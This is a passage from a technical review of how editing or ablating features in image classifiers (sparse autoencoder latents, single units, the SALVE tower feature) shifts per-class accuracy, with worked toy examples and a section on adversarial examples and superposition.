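The exact splits by Hesse and colleagues leave a classifier's predictions unchanged, but an SAE reproduces a layer only approximately. When Lim and colleagues passed CLIP's activations through their SAE without editing anything, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. Removing a latent and comparing the result with the original network would wrongly attribute those 3.4 points to the latent as well. Some classes may lose much more than the average, so a study of side effects needs the unedited reconstruction's accuracy on each class as a baseline.

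Stevens and colleagues avoid this loss by adding the reconstruction error back after the edit. They calculate e = x − x̂, change the latents from f to f′, decode them and add e:

x′ = W_dec f′ + b_dec + e = x + W_dec(f′ − f)

Without an edit, x′ equals x. Setting latent k to zero subtracts only f_k times its direction from x. But if the SAE captured only part of the wheel signal, the rest stays in e and still raises the vehicle scores. The edit then makes wheels look less important than they are.

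The error can be large. In CLIP's last layer, allowing more active latents improved reconstruction but lowered the monosemanticity score:

| Latents allowed per image | Variance reproduced | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "blue feathers" latent on a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another network, DINOv2, they suppressed a "sand" latent across a whole picture, and a classifier that labels each part of the image changed the sand's label to "earth" or "water". The labels for the other parts hardly changed, which they take as evidence that the latents work independently.

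The blue-feathers result is convincing for that photograph, because the newly predicted species fits the missing colour. The sand result is a weaker test of side effects, because the latent was probably inactive on most of the picture and suppressing it there would have changed little. Stevens and colleagues also didn't report accuracy for each class, and one blue jay can't show what the same edit does to other blue birds. Sparse autoencoder edits also need a comparison with an arbitrary edit of the same kind. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes both the unedited reconstruction and the suppression of a random latent.

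### Larger dictionaries and different starting points

With more latents, an SAE can replace a broad latent with several narrower ones. Shi and colleagues warn that this may reduce the training loss without revealing more features in the network. In the invented layer, a cat on a car gives wheel and fur a strength of 1 each, for a total activation of 2. A third latent that points halfway between them can rebuild the same activations at a strength of 1.81. Adding this "cat on a car" latent therefore lowers the loss, although the layer stores only wheels and fur. Shi and colleagues describe a more extreme case in which 1,000 randomly constructed latents have a lower loss than the best pair.

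Similarly, a wheel latent could split into one latent for car wheels and another for truck wheels. Suppressing the car-wheel latent would then not affect photographs of trucks. That could be a useful edit, but it would no longer test what happens when the classifier loses its wheel feature.

A narrower latent can also represent part of what a broader one would normally represent, which researchers call absorption. For example, a fire-engine latent might include the wheels, leaving the general wheel latent inactive on fire engines. Suppressing the wheel latent would then not change how the classifier labels fire engines, and someone could wrongly conclude that it doesn't need wheels to recognise them. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, but its evidence comes from language models.

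Very wide SAEs of CLIP seem to contain some extremely narrow latents. With 64 times as many latents as units, the best monosemanticity score was 1.00, although the average in the last layer fell to 0.13. A perfect score requires nearly identical images, so the latent that reached it may respond to only a few near-duplicates.

For some features, no particular number of latents is correct. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) finds that both the units and the SAE latents for curve detectors in InceptionV1 divide orientations into narrow ranges. The paper instead uses blocks that can each represent a small space of several dimensions, and one block covered every orientation. On this account, the network has one feature that varies continuously, and the separate curve detectors are pieces of it.

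The features an SAE learns may also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same layer of a language model with different starting weights. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, only 30% were shared across the different starts. TopK SAEs varied more between starts than ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty.

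Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents recurring across SAEs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other latents have weak individual effects, but groups of them can represent the same small subspace in each SAE and divide it differently. If image classifiers behave similarly, one SAE might have a latent for car and truck wheels while another divides wheels by angle. Latents from the two SAEs would then affect different sets of classes, even though the classifier is the same. A researcher who finds that editing one latent has a side effect should therefore repeat the edit with a second SAE or remove the whole subspace that the related latents share.

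## How changing one feature moves several classes

Removing a feature from the penultimate layer changes each class score by an amount that can be calculated directly from the weights. The same calculation explains why the removal can affect two classes very differently even when the feature has equal weight for both.

### The arithmetic of removing a feature

The score of class i is z_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j + b_i. If feature f has activation a on an image, setting it to zero takes the term w_if a out of this sum:

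change in z_i = −w_if a

A class with a positive weight loses score, a class with a negative weight gains, and a class with a weight of zero stays where it was. But the prediction depends on the gaps between scores. For classes i and k,

change in (z_i − z_k) = −(w_if − w_kf) a

If w_if and w_kf are equal, the gap between classes i and k stays the same. The feature then doesn't help distinguish i from k, although it raises both scores relative to every class with a lower weight. If w_if is larger than w_kf, i's lead over k shrinks, but k overtakes i only if (w_if − w_kf) a is greater than i's original lead.

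An invented classifier with four classes and no biases shows what this can do to accuracy. It imitates the tower feature in *SALVE*, whose suppression mainly hurts petrol pumps:

church = 3 × tower + 4 × glass
pump = 3 × tower + 2 × hose
truck = 3 × panel
chain saw = 4 × blade − tower

The church photograph has tower 1 and glass 1. The pump photograph has tower 1, hose 1 and panel 1. The saw photograph has blade 0.8, tower 0.5 and panel 1. Here are the scores before and after removing the tower feature:

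| Photograph | Tower | Church | Pump | Truck | Chain saw | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Church | Present | 7 | 3 | 0 | −1 | Church |
| Church | Removed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Church |
| Pump | Present | 3 | 5 | 3 | −1 | Pump |
| Pump | Removed | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Truck |
| Chain saw | Present | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.7 | Truck |
| Chain saw | Removed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.2 | Chain saw |

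"Church" and "pump" have the same weight on the tower feature, and removing it lowers each class's score by 3 points on its own photograph. On the church photograph, "church" still leads by 4 points because its closest rival, "pump", loses just as much. On the pump photograph, "church" and "truck" both start 2 points behind "pump". "Church" falls along with "pump", but "truck" doesn't use the tower feature, so it moves into the lead. On the chain saw photograph, "truck" starts 0.3 points ahead, and removing the tower feature raises the "chain saw" score by 0.5, which is enough to overtake it.

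So removing one feature leaves the prediction for one class unchanged, makes another wrong and corrects a third. Accuracy on the three photographs is two out of three both before and after the removal.

A class can gain from a change to a feature even if its own weight on that feature is zero. In a truck photograph with panel 1, hose 1 and tower 0.5, "pump" beats "truck" by 3.5 to 3. Removing the tower lowers "pump" to 2 and leaves "truck" at 3, so "truck" wins. You couldn't predict this gain from the weights for "truck" alone, because it comes from the drop in the score for "pump".

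Weakening a feature by a fraction s changes every gap by s times as much as removing the feature entirely. The pump photograph stays correctly classified until the tower feature has lost two thirds of its strength, while the saw photograph needs a reduction of more than 60% to be corrected. Weakening the tower feature by 65% would therefore correct the saw photograph and keep the pump photograph correct. In a real dataset, thousands of photographs would each have their own threshold.

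Some researchers replace a feature with its average value ā instead of zero. The score then changes by −w_if (a − ā), so scores also change for images without the feature. If the tower feature's average activation were 0.2, every photograph without a tower would get an extra 0.6 for both "church" and "pump". This may be one reason why Morcos and colleagues found that replacing features with their averages harmed performance more than setting them to zero.

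### When the feature lies in an earlier layer

The effect of removing a feature in an earlier layer also depends on the other features in the image. Suppose a unit in the penultimate layer computes ReLU(tower + stone − 1). If tower and stone are both 1, removing the tower feature lowers the unit from 1 to 0. If tower is 1 and stone is 0, the unit is already at 0, so the removal doesn't change it. If tower is 1 and stone is 0.5, the unit falls by 0.5, although multiplying activation by gradient would give a fall of 1.

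Removing a feature can also activate a unit. If another unit computes ReLU(chimney − tower) and both features have a strength of 1, removing the tower feature raises that unit from 0 to 1. This changes the score of every class with a nonzero weight on the unit, including classes unrelated to towers.

Morcos and colleagues found that removing an early feature did more damage than removing a later one in all three networks they tested. One possible reason is that an early feature feeds many later ones. But the early layers of those networks also have fewer units, so each unit carries a larger share of its layer's information, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

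In transformers, removing one feature can also change others, because the network repeatedly rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. For example, dividing the activations 3 and 4 by their combined length of 5 gives 0.6 and 0.8. Removing the first feature reduces the length to 4, so the second rises from 0.8 to 1. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) points out that this normalisation can hide changes in the class scores even when the decision changes, and therefore measures accuracy instead. Removing the units that its method linked to a concept lowered a CLIP transformer's accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random units.

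In CLIP, a neuron's effect on the output also depends on the route it takes through the model. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, distinguish three effects. The direct effect is what a neuron adds to the output without passing through any later layer, and it is negligible. The second-order effect passes through the later attention layers, which move information between image patches, and then straight to the output. The indirect effect is the total change in the output when someone alters the neuron and every later layer recomputes its activations.

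When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in one layer with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. Doing the same to the indirect effects lowered it only to 52.3%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers change their activations and partly make up for the loss. A calculation that treats the later layers as fixed can therefore overstate an edit's effect.

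### Selectivity and overall importance

Removing one feature affects classes so differently that the average effect over all of them can be misleading. A 2018 dispute over the importance of single units was largely about this problem.

Morcos and colleagues asked why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training images. They trained networks on partly random labels, which a network can only memorise, and then removed more and more units. These networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. They also compared 200 networks trained with true labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

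If good networks depend less on single units, highly selective units might be less important than they look. To test this, Morcos and colleagues removed one unit at a time and compared the rise in test loss with the unit's class selectivity index. On handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage, though almost all of this correlation came from the early layers. In ResNet-50, selective channels mattered no more than unselective ones. The results were similar when the researchers replaced selectivity with mutual information, which can also be high for a unit that carries information about several classes.

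They concluded that selective units might even harm a network, and that studying a network through the images that best activate its units may be misleading. They added that the conclusion might not extend to features such as wheels, because they had measured selectivity only for classes.

### Measuring every class separately

Zhou and colleagues repeated the removals but recorded the accuracy of each class. In one network, an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%. Accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom", or about 46 and 30 of the 200 test photographs in each class.

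A loss of 0.2 points averaged over 365 classes adds up to about 73 points of class accuracy, and these two classes account for 38 of them. The loss was concentrated in a few classes, so it was barely visible in the overall figure.

Two other units show the same pattern:

| Unit responds to | Classes that lost the most |
| --- | --- |
| Waterfalls | Waterfall (−50 points), fountain, hot spring |
| Trade signs on a white background | Ambulance, tow truck, pop bottle |

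The trade-sign unit in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet probably has one meaning, but changing it still affects very different classes. Ambulances and pop bottles look nothing alike as whole objects, but both often carry large lettering. In a classifier with 365 classes, a 50-point fall in one class's accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the place network, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of this could be chance, because the largest drop among 365 classes will look big even if the removal does little. But chance can't explain the whole effect, because removing randomly rotated directions instead of units usually caused a smaller drop in the worst-affected class.

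Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the original finding that removing selective units reduces overall accuracy less than removing unselective ones. However, removing selective units did more damage to the class that was hurt most. Both results are sound, but only the class-level result is useful for finding an edit's side effects.

It is still hard to predict which class a change will affect most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-affected class for each unit from the unit's selectivity for every class. It was right for 38% of the units in networks it hadn't seen, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes. Predictions based on the visual concepts that the units responded to were about as accurate. The effect on each class also depends on the weights and the competing classes' scores, as the tower example shows.

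A few classes gained slightly from each removal. Zhou and colleagues saw no meaningful connection between these classes and the unit, so they did not show them in detail. The gap formula suggests why no connection is needed. A class gains when the removal weakens another class that had been beating it, even if the unit detects nothing in the gaining class's own images.

Removing several units does much more damage than removing one. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, starting with those whose loss hurt a chosen class most. Removing five units lowered that class's accuracy by an average of 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. The averages may be a little too high if the team used the same photographs to choose the units and to measure the damage. They cover only the chosen class, so they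 don't show how much accuracy other classes lost.

How much one unit matters depends partly on training. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer, removing any one of its units did less harm to the worst-affected class, and fewer units matched a recognisable concept. Units in the preceding layer became more important. Batch normalisation, which standardises activations during training, also reduced the class losses. A small side effect from removing one unit may therefore only mean that the network has spread the feature over many units.

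### Small networks and transformers

The effect of removing one unit is easier to see in a network with few units and few classes. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 20 units in its first hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by around 30 on 6 and 8, and by less than 10 on the other four. Removing unit 19 mainly reduced accuracy on the digit 1, and at least four of the 20 units hardly mattered.

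Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training had traded lower accuracy on a few digits for higher accuracy on many more. They also found that removing groups of filters from VGG-19, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, raised accuracy on particular classes.

Vision transformers show similar links between classes. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) describes an experiment with 20 broad classes, such as fish and insects. The experimenters took one class at a time and removed neurons until accuracy on it fell by 50% or 80%. Fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles tended to lose accuracy together, and the neurons removed for insects overlapped with those removed for other invertebrates.

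Removing class A could hurt class B more than removing B hurt A. The tower example shows how this can happen. Removing the tower is enough to make the classifier get the pump photograph wrong, but it still classifies the church photograph correctly. Removing all the evidence for "church" requires removing both tower and glass. This leaves the church photograph with a score of 0 for every class, and the classifier gets the pump photograph wrong as well.

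At the 80% target, the damage spread to many more classes. *Modularity in Transformers* suggests that the attention layers, which the experiment left unchanged, still carried a strong signal for the target class. If so, the experimenters had to remove many neurons that were needed for other classes.

### Training networks to be less selective

Measuring each class doesn't settle whether selective units are good for a network. Removing a unit shows what happens to a network that has learned to work with that unit. A network trained differently might never have needed it. *Selectivity considered harmful*, which Morcos co-wrote, therefore tests the question by changing the training loss:

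loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. With a moderate penalty, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, rose from 51.6% to 53.6%, while average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 could lose more than half of its selectivity with no loss of accuracy, and losing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, and a strong reward reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to about 25%.

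These results show that a network can reach good overall accuracy without highly selective units, but its features may still be just as specific to certain classes, since a selective feature could move from one unit to a direction across many. *Selectivity considered harmful* tests for this by searching for the most selective directions in each layer. Selectivity fell in these directions too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Those layers are the closest to the class scores, so editing a direction there might still have concentrated effects on a few classes. The accuracy figures are also overall averages, so some classes may have lost accuracy while others gained.

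The timing of the penalty may matter too. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), discouraging selectivity from the start of training lowered accuracy significantly, but introducing the penalty after five epochs made no substantial difference. Selective units might help a network learn and become less necessary afterwards. The drop in accuracy from an early penalty is hard to reconcile with the improvement on Tiny ImageNet, unless the effect varies between networks or datasets.

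### Changing the picture instead of the network

If editing a photograph raises the activation of feature f by Δa, the gap between classes i and k changes by (w_if − w_kf) Δa, the same formula with the opposite sign. Suppose the invented classifier is given a photo of a truck in which the panel and hose features each have activation 1, so "truck" scores 3 and "pump" scores 2. Pasting in a tower with activation 1 raises "pump" to 5 and "church" to 3, so the classifier predicts "pump".

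Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used this principle to predict errors in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. They first described each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by marking the image regions with the unit's top 0.5% of activations, then searching for a combination of labels that covered the same regions. One unit's description was "(water or river) and not blue". A description's score is the area it shares with the unit's regions, divided by the total area that either covers. Allowing up to ten labels raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still low, so the descriptions leave out much of what the units do.

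Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the units by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. They then looked at the units with the largest weights for each class and searched their descriptions for anything that didn't fit the class. One unit that contributed strongly to "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the prediction changed to "clean room".

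The unit for water that isn't blue contributed to "swimming hole". Colouring the water blue should therefore remove some of the evidence for that class, and the prediction did change to "grotto". This edit works like an ablation, but it changes the image instead of the network.

The two errors seem to have different causes. The blue water also misled several other networks trained on the same photographs, so the link between water colour and place probably comes from the data. The igloo didn't have the same effect across the other networks, which suggests that its link to clean rooms was an accident of this ResNet-18. If a pasted object was too small, the network usually still predicted the original class, as you would expect if the change in activation has to exceed that class's lead.

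These are selected examples, and an igloo activates more than one unit. Removing the "clean room" unit and checking whether the prediction returns to "corridor" would test the explanation more directly.

Gandelsman and colleagues automated the search in CLIP and measured how often it worked. They found that a neuron's second-order effect points mostly in one direction, which they could describe with a short list of words or phrases. One neuron's list included stretch limousines, yachts, pinstriped suits and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. In CLIP, the text vectors for the class names serve as the weights. The relevant direction for making CLIP mistake a ship for a truck is the "truck" vector minus the "ship" vector, which is analogous to the difference w_if − w_kf.

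For each pair of classes, Gandelsman and colleagues chose the 100 neurons whose directions were most aligned with this difference and collected the words that these neurons most strongly associated with the wrong class. A language model combined the words with the name of the correct class in short descriptions, and an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures. The researchers removed pictures that showed the wrong class or lacked the correct one. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP:

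| Picture → wrong answer | Words from relevant neurons | Words closest to the difference | Words from random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The middle column is the most useful comparison, because its words also point towards the wrong class but don't come from the neurons. In most rows, the neurons gave much better results, so they contained information about CLIP's errors that the text vectors alone did not. The difference for birds and frogs is small compared with the variation between the three runs.

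Each test offered only two classes, and CLIP still chose the correct one for most of the pictures despite the extra evidence against it. Some of the words may also describe scenes where deer live, in which case the error would come from a shared background rather than from a neuron with unrelated meanings.

### Small changes to many pixels

An attacker can also change the prediction by altering every pixel so slightly that the picture looks the same to a person. Superposition is one possible explanation for why this works. A network can use negative biases to remove small false signals between overlapping features, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that this fails if the sum of those signals is too large.

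Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.02, some positively and some negatively. Changing each by 0.1 in random directions typically produces a false signal of about 0.02 in the target. If an attacker chooses each direction so that all the contributions have the same sign, the false signal is 0.2. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks closely followed the number of features stored per dimension.

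Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the gap between two classes to predict the side effects of an attack. The most efficient way to move the activations from class s towards class t is along w_t − w_s, where w_t and w_s are the two classes' lists of weights. For any other class c, the effect is then proportional to

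r_c = w_c · (w_t − w_s)

In the invented classifier, an attack that turns a truck into a pump would increase the tower and hose features in a ratio of 3 to 2 and reduce the panel feature by as much as it increases tower. For every 13 points "pump" gains, "church" gains 9, "truck" loses 9 and "chain saw" loses 3. "Church" rises even though it is not the target because it shares the tower feature with "pump".

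Stevinson and colleagues first tested their theory in small linear networks that had to store more classes than they had dimensions. The attacks found by a standard search method closely matched the predicted ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score. Across attacks, they compared the predicted and actual effects on every class except the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. With 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100.

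The highest figure is less surprising given that the network had only two dimensions. Two numbers determined all ten class scores, so an attack had little freedom to change the "truck" and "car" scores without changing the others in a predictable way. That network was also much less accurate than the one with ten dimensions, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%.

A network can also lose dimensions without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained further transformers with a final layer of 384 units and increasing amounts of weight decay. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The number of units in a layer is therefore a poor guide to how far an attack on one class will affect the others. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition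 is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only cause, and an attack may exploit some other weakness if that requires a smaller change to the image.

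## The tower feature: churches, petrol pumps and chain saws

The tower feature in the invented classifier has a real counterpart, which Vegard Flovik of the Norwegian company DNV found in a ten-class network and described in *SALVE* in December 2025. Weakening this one feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, changed it little on churches and slightly improved it on chain saws. Flovik gives a plausible explanation for each result, but the experiments don't rule out others.

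### The network and its latents

The network is a ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50 and has 512 activations in its penultimate layer. Flovik started from a version trained on ImageNet, replaced its decision layer and trained it for ten more epochs on Imagenette, a selection of ten ImageNet classes. The classes include churches, petrol pumps, chain saws, golf balls and English springers, a breed of dog.

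Flovik then trained an autoencoder on the 512 activations, with a penalty on the size of the latents. Its encoder has no ReLU, so each latent is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and it can be negative. One latent can therefore represent one thing when positive and another when negative, much like the two features that share a dimension in Elhage and colleagues' toy network.

To find the latents associated with a class, Flovik averages each latent over the class's images and ranks the averages by absolute value. Latents that are rarely active, or positive on some images and negative on others, have averages near zero. The ranking shows how active a latent is on a class, but not whether it raises the class's score.

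Each class tended to have one dominant latent and weaker latents for details. In heat maps for one photograph of a golf ball, the strongest latent covered the whole ball, the next covered its surface texture, and two more responded to parts of the golf club. The tower latent is one of the weaker latents that respond to details.

### Turning down the units behind a feature

Flovik edits the weights of the decision layer:

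w'_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 ± α|c_j|)

Here c_j is how much the chosen latent adds to unit j when the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign suppresses the feature and the plus sign enhances it. With α = 1, suppression reduces a unit's weight for every class to 70% of its original value if c_j = 0.3, and leaves it unchanged if c_j = 0.

The edit shrinks every class's weight on unit j by the same factor, which has the same effect as scaling down unit j itself. The autoencoder only supplies the factors and is not part of the edited classifier, so the edit avoids the accuracy loss that comes from passing activations through an SAE. At α = 0 the network is exactly the original.

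But turning down the units that carry a feature differs from removing the feature, because other features may share those units. In the invented layer where wheels and fur share unit 1, setting the wheel latent to zero left the cat photograph's lead of 2.2 over "bus" unchanged. The wheel direction has a component of 0.8 on unit 1, so turning down the units at α = 1 leaves unit 1 with a fifth of its strength, and the lead shrinks to 1.88. At α = 1.25 unit 1 is completely off, which is equivalent to ablating it.

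Because the formula uses an absolute value, suppression also differs from removal on units where the tower direction has a negative component. Suppose that component is −0.5, so that a tower at strength 1 lowers the unit's activation from 1.2 to 0.7. Removing the tower would bring the activation back up to 1.2, but suppression with α = 1 halves it to 0.35.

With a large enough α, the edit switches off every unit that the latent affects even slightly, and it does so for all ten classes.

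### What happened to the three classes

The photographs that most strongly activate the tower latent show churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. When Flovik suppressed the latent, accuracy fell on pumps, rose slightly on chain saws and was largely unchanged on churches. Enhancing the latent raised accuracy on pumps and lowered it slightly on chain saws.

The reversal follows partly from the arithmetic. As long as suppression doesn't switch any unit off completely, enhancing by α changes every class score by the same amount as suppressing by α, in the opposite direction. Different photographs are close enough to the boundary to change class in each case, so the enhancement result makes it less likely that the effect on chain saws was an accident of a few images, but it adds little evidence about the cause.

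Flovik suggests that the network relies on the tower feature to recognise certain older, column-shaped petrol pumps. If so, the newly misclassified photographs should mostly show old pumps, and the network should still recognise modern ones. Sorting the errors by type of pump would be a quick way to check this, but Flovik doesn't report doing so.

### Did the churches have spare features?

Flovik thinks churches survived because the network has other features for them, such as stained glass and steeples. This is an inference from the unchanged accuracy. Flovik didn't remove the stained glass feature as well, for example, to see whether accuracy then fell. (Steeples are an odd example of a spare feature anyway, since a steeple is a kind of tower.)

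Flovik also found that suppressing the dominant church latent reduced accuracy on churches to near zero, which complicates the explanation. If stained glass alone were enough to identify a church, the classifier should still have recognised some of them. Perhaps the dominant latent combines the various signs of a church, or perhaps suppressing it also turned down the units that carry the spare features. But the classifier may also recognise churches without the tower feature because it relies on one very strong church feature, with few others that could replace it.

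The church class may have kept its lead partly because the score for "petrol pump" also fell, as in the invented classifier. Flovik reports accuracy for each class. Recording each class's score on the church photographs would show whether the lead over "petrol pump" changed.

### Why chain saws gained

Flovik concludes that the network has learned a "spurious negative correlation", so that the tower feature inhibits "chain saw". A negative weight would produce the observed effect, but so would a drop in the score of a rival class that had scored highest on some of the chain saw photographs.

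Suppose "petrol pump" scores 5.0 on a photograph of a chain saw, "chain saw" 4.8 and "golf ball" 3.0. Suppressing the tower feature could correct the classification either by raising "chain saw" by 0.5 or by lowering "petrol pump" by 0.5. The lead of "chain saw" over "golf ball" shows which happened, because it grows from 1.8 to 2.3 in the first case and stays at 1.8 in the second.

The edit itself could also be responsible. It turns down units that the tower feature shares with other features, so it can change the scores of a chain saw photograph in which the tower latent is zero. Subtracting the tower latent from the activations, without changing the weights, would rule this out. Photographs where the latent is zero would then keep the same scores, so any remaining gain would have to come from photographs where it is active. Suppressing an unrelated latent of similar size would also be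 a useful control, because many different edits could produce a small gain on one class out of ten.

Even if the tower counts against "chain saw", the correlation may not be spurious. Chain saw photographs may contain fewer towers than photographs of churches and pumps, in which case a tower is reasonable evidence against a chain saw. The network would be relying too much on towers only if it often misclassified chain saws near a tower.

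### How much suppression a class can take

Flovik also proposes a number for how much a class relies on a feature. Leaving out the bias, the score of class i after suppression is

z'_i(α) = Σ_j w_ij x_j · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

The critical threshold, α_crit, is the smallest α that brings this score to zero. While α is too small to switch any unit off, the maximum makes no difference, and the sum splits into two parts:

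z'_i(α) = Σ_j w_ij x_j − α Σ_j |c_j| w_ij x_j = z_i − αR_i

The first part, z_i, is the original score. R_i adds up the same contributions, but each one counts in proportion to how strongly the latent uses that unit. Setting the result to zero gives

α_crit ≈ z_i / R_i

Suppose two units contribute 4 and 2 to a class's score, with |c_j| of 0.8 and 0.1. Then z is 6 and R is 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.4, so the estimate is 6 / 3.4, or about 1.76. The exact value is 10:

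| α | First unit | Second unit | Exact score | Linear estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 1.76 | 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −11.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −28.0 |

The first unit is off from α = 1.25 onwards, but the linear formula keeps subtracting as if the unit's contribution could go below zero. The remaining evidence comes from the second unit, which has very little to do with the feature. The score reaches zero only when that evidence is removed too, so the exact value of α at which this happens mostly measures how much subtraction the second unit requires.

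A photograph is usually misclassified well before then, because a rival class only has to overtake the correct one. Suppose a rival gets a contribution of 4 from a third unit with |c_j| = 0.4. At α = 1 the correct class still leads by 2.6 to 2.4, but the rival overtakes it at about α = 1.11. The correct class regains the lead at about 1.43, because suppression is now lowering the rival's score while the second unit has lost little. The prediction is therefore wrong only between 1.11 and 1.43, a range you can't work out from either 1.76 or 10.

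Because a zero score is not the same as a wrong prediction, Flovik compares both versions of α_crit with α_50%, the strength at which accuracy on the class falls to half. In the ResNet-18, the exact values agreed fairly well with α_50% and with the linear estimate. The linear formula was a reasonable approximation because most units were still partly on at the critical strength.

Flovik describes the linear estimate as a lower bound. That holds if every contribution is positive, as in the table, but can fail if some are negative. With contributions of 3 and −1 and |c_j| of 0.5 and 1.0, the estimate is 2 / 0.5 = 4, but the exact score reaches zero at α = 2. The estimate is too high because the linear formula lets the negative contribution pass zero and count as evidence for the class, which the actual edit can't do.

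Classes are harder to compare by their α_crit for two reasons. First, the exact method leaves out images whose score never drops below zero, and these are likely to include the images that depend least on the feature. A class with many of them would look more dependent than it is. Second, α_crit depends on the length of the latent's direction. Doubling every c_j doubles R and halves α_crit without changing the classifier. Flovik's training loss doesn't constrain these lengths, so a class might have a low α_crit only because its latent has a long direction. Dividing each direction by its length before the edit would remove this second problem.

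### Other ways to suppress a class

In one demonstration, Flovik gave the network a picture containing both a church and a golf ball, and the network classified it as a church. Suppressing the dominant church latent changed the answer to "golf ball", and so did enhancing the golf ball latent. On the test set, suppressing the church latent disabled the church class with little effect on the other nine classes.

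Two other methods did about as well. One adapts ROME, a technique for editing facts in language models. It takes the activations for a single church photograph and changes the decision layer so that the church score on that photograph becomes −10. The other is activation steering, which adds a fixed multiple of the latent's direction to the activations of every image. For a latent with a positive average on the class, the steered activations are

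x̃_j = x_j − βc_j

where β sets the strength. The score of class i then changes by −β Σ_j w_ij c_j. This amount contains no x_j, so it is the same for every image.

In this network, steering therefore amounts to changing the ten biases. Flovik lists permanence as an advantage of editing the weights, since steering needs extra code whenever the classifier runs. But at the penultimate layer, someone could make steering permanent too by storing the steered biases in the network.

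The success of all three methods also suggests that disabling one class is an easy test. Subtracting a large enough number from the church bias would stop the network from ever predicting "church", without using a feature or reducing accuracy on any other class. The small side effects of suppressing the church latent are therefore weak evidence that the latent represents only churches.

Where the methods differ is in what they do to individual images. For the cat photograph in the invented layer, with an edit aimed at the wheel feature, the scores are:

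| Edit | Cat | Bus | Lead of "cat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| Wheel latent set to zero | 2.0 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| Weights rescaled, α = 1 | 1.36 | −0.52 | 1.88 |
| Steering, β = 1 | 3.0 | −2.1 | 5.1 |

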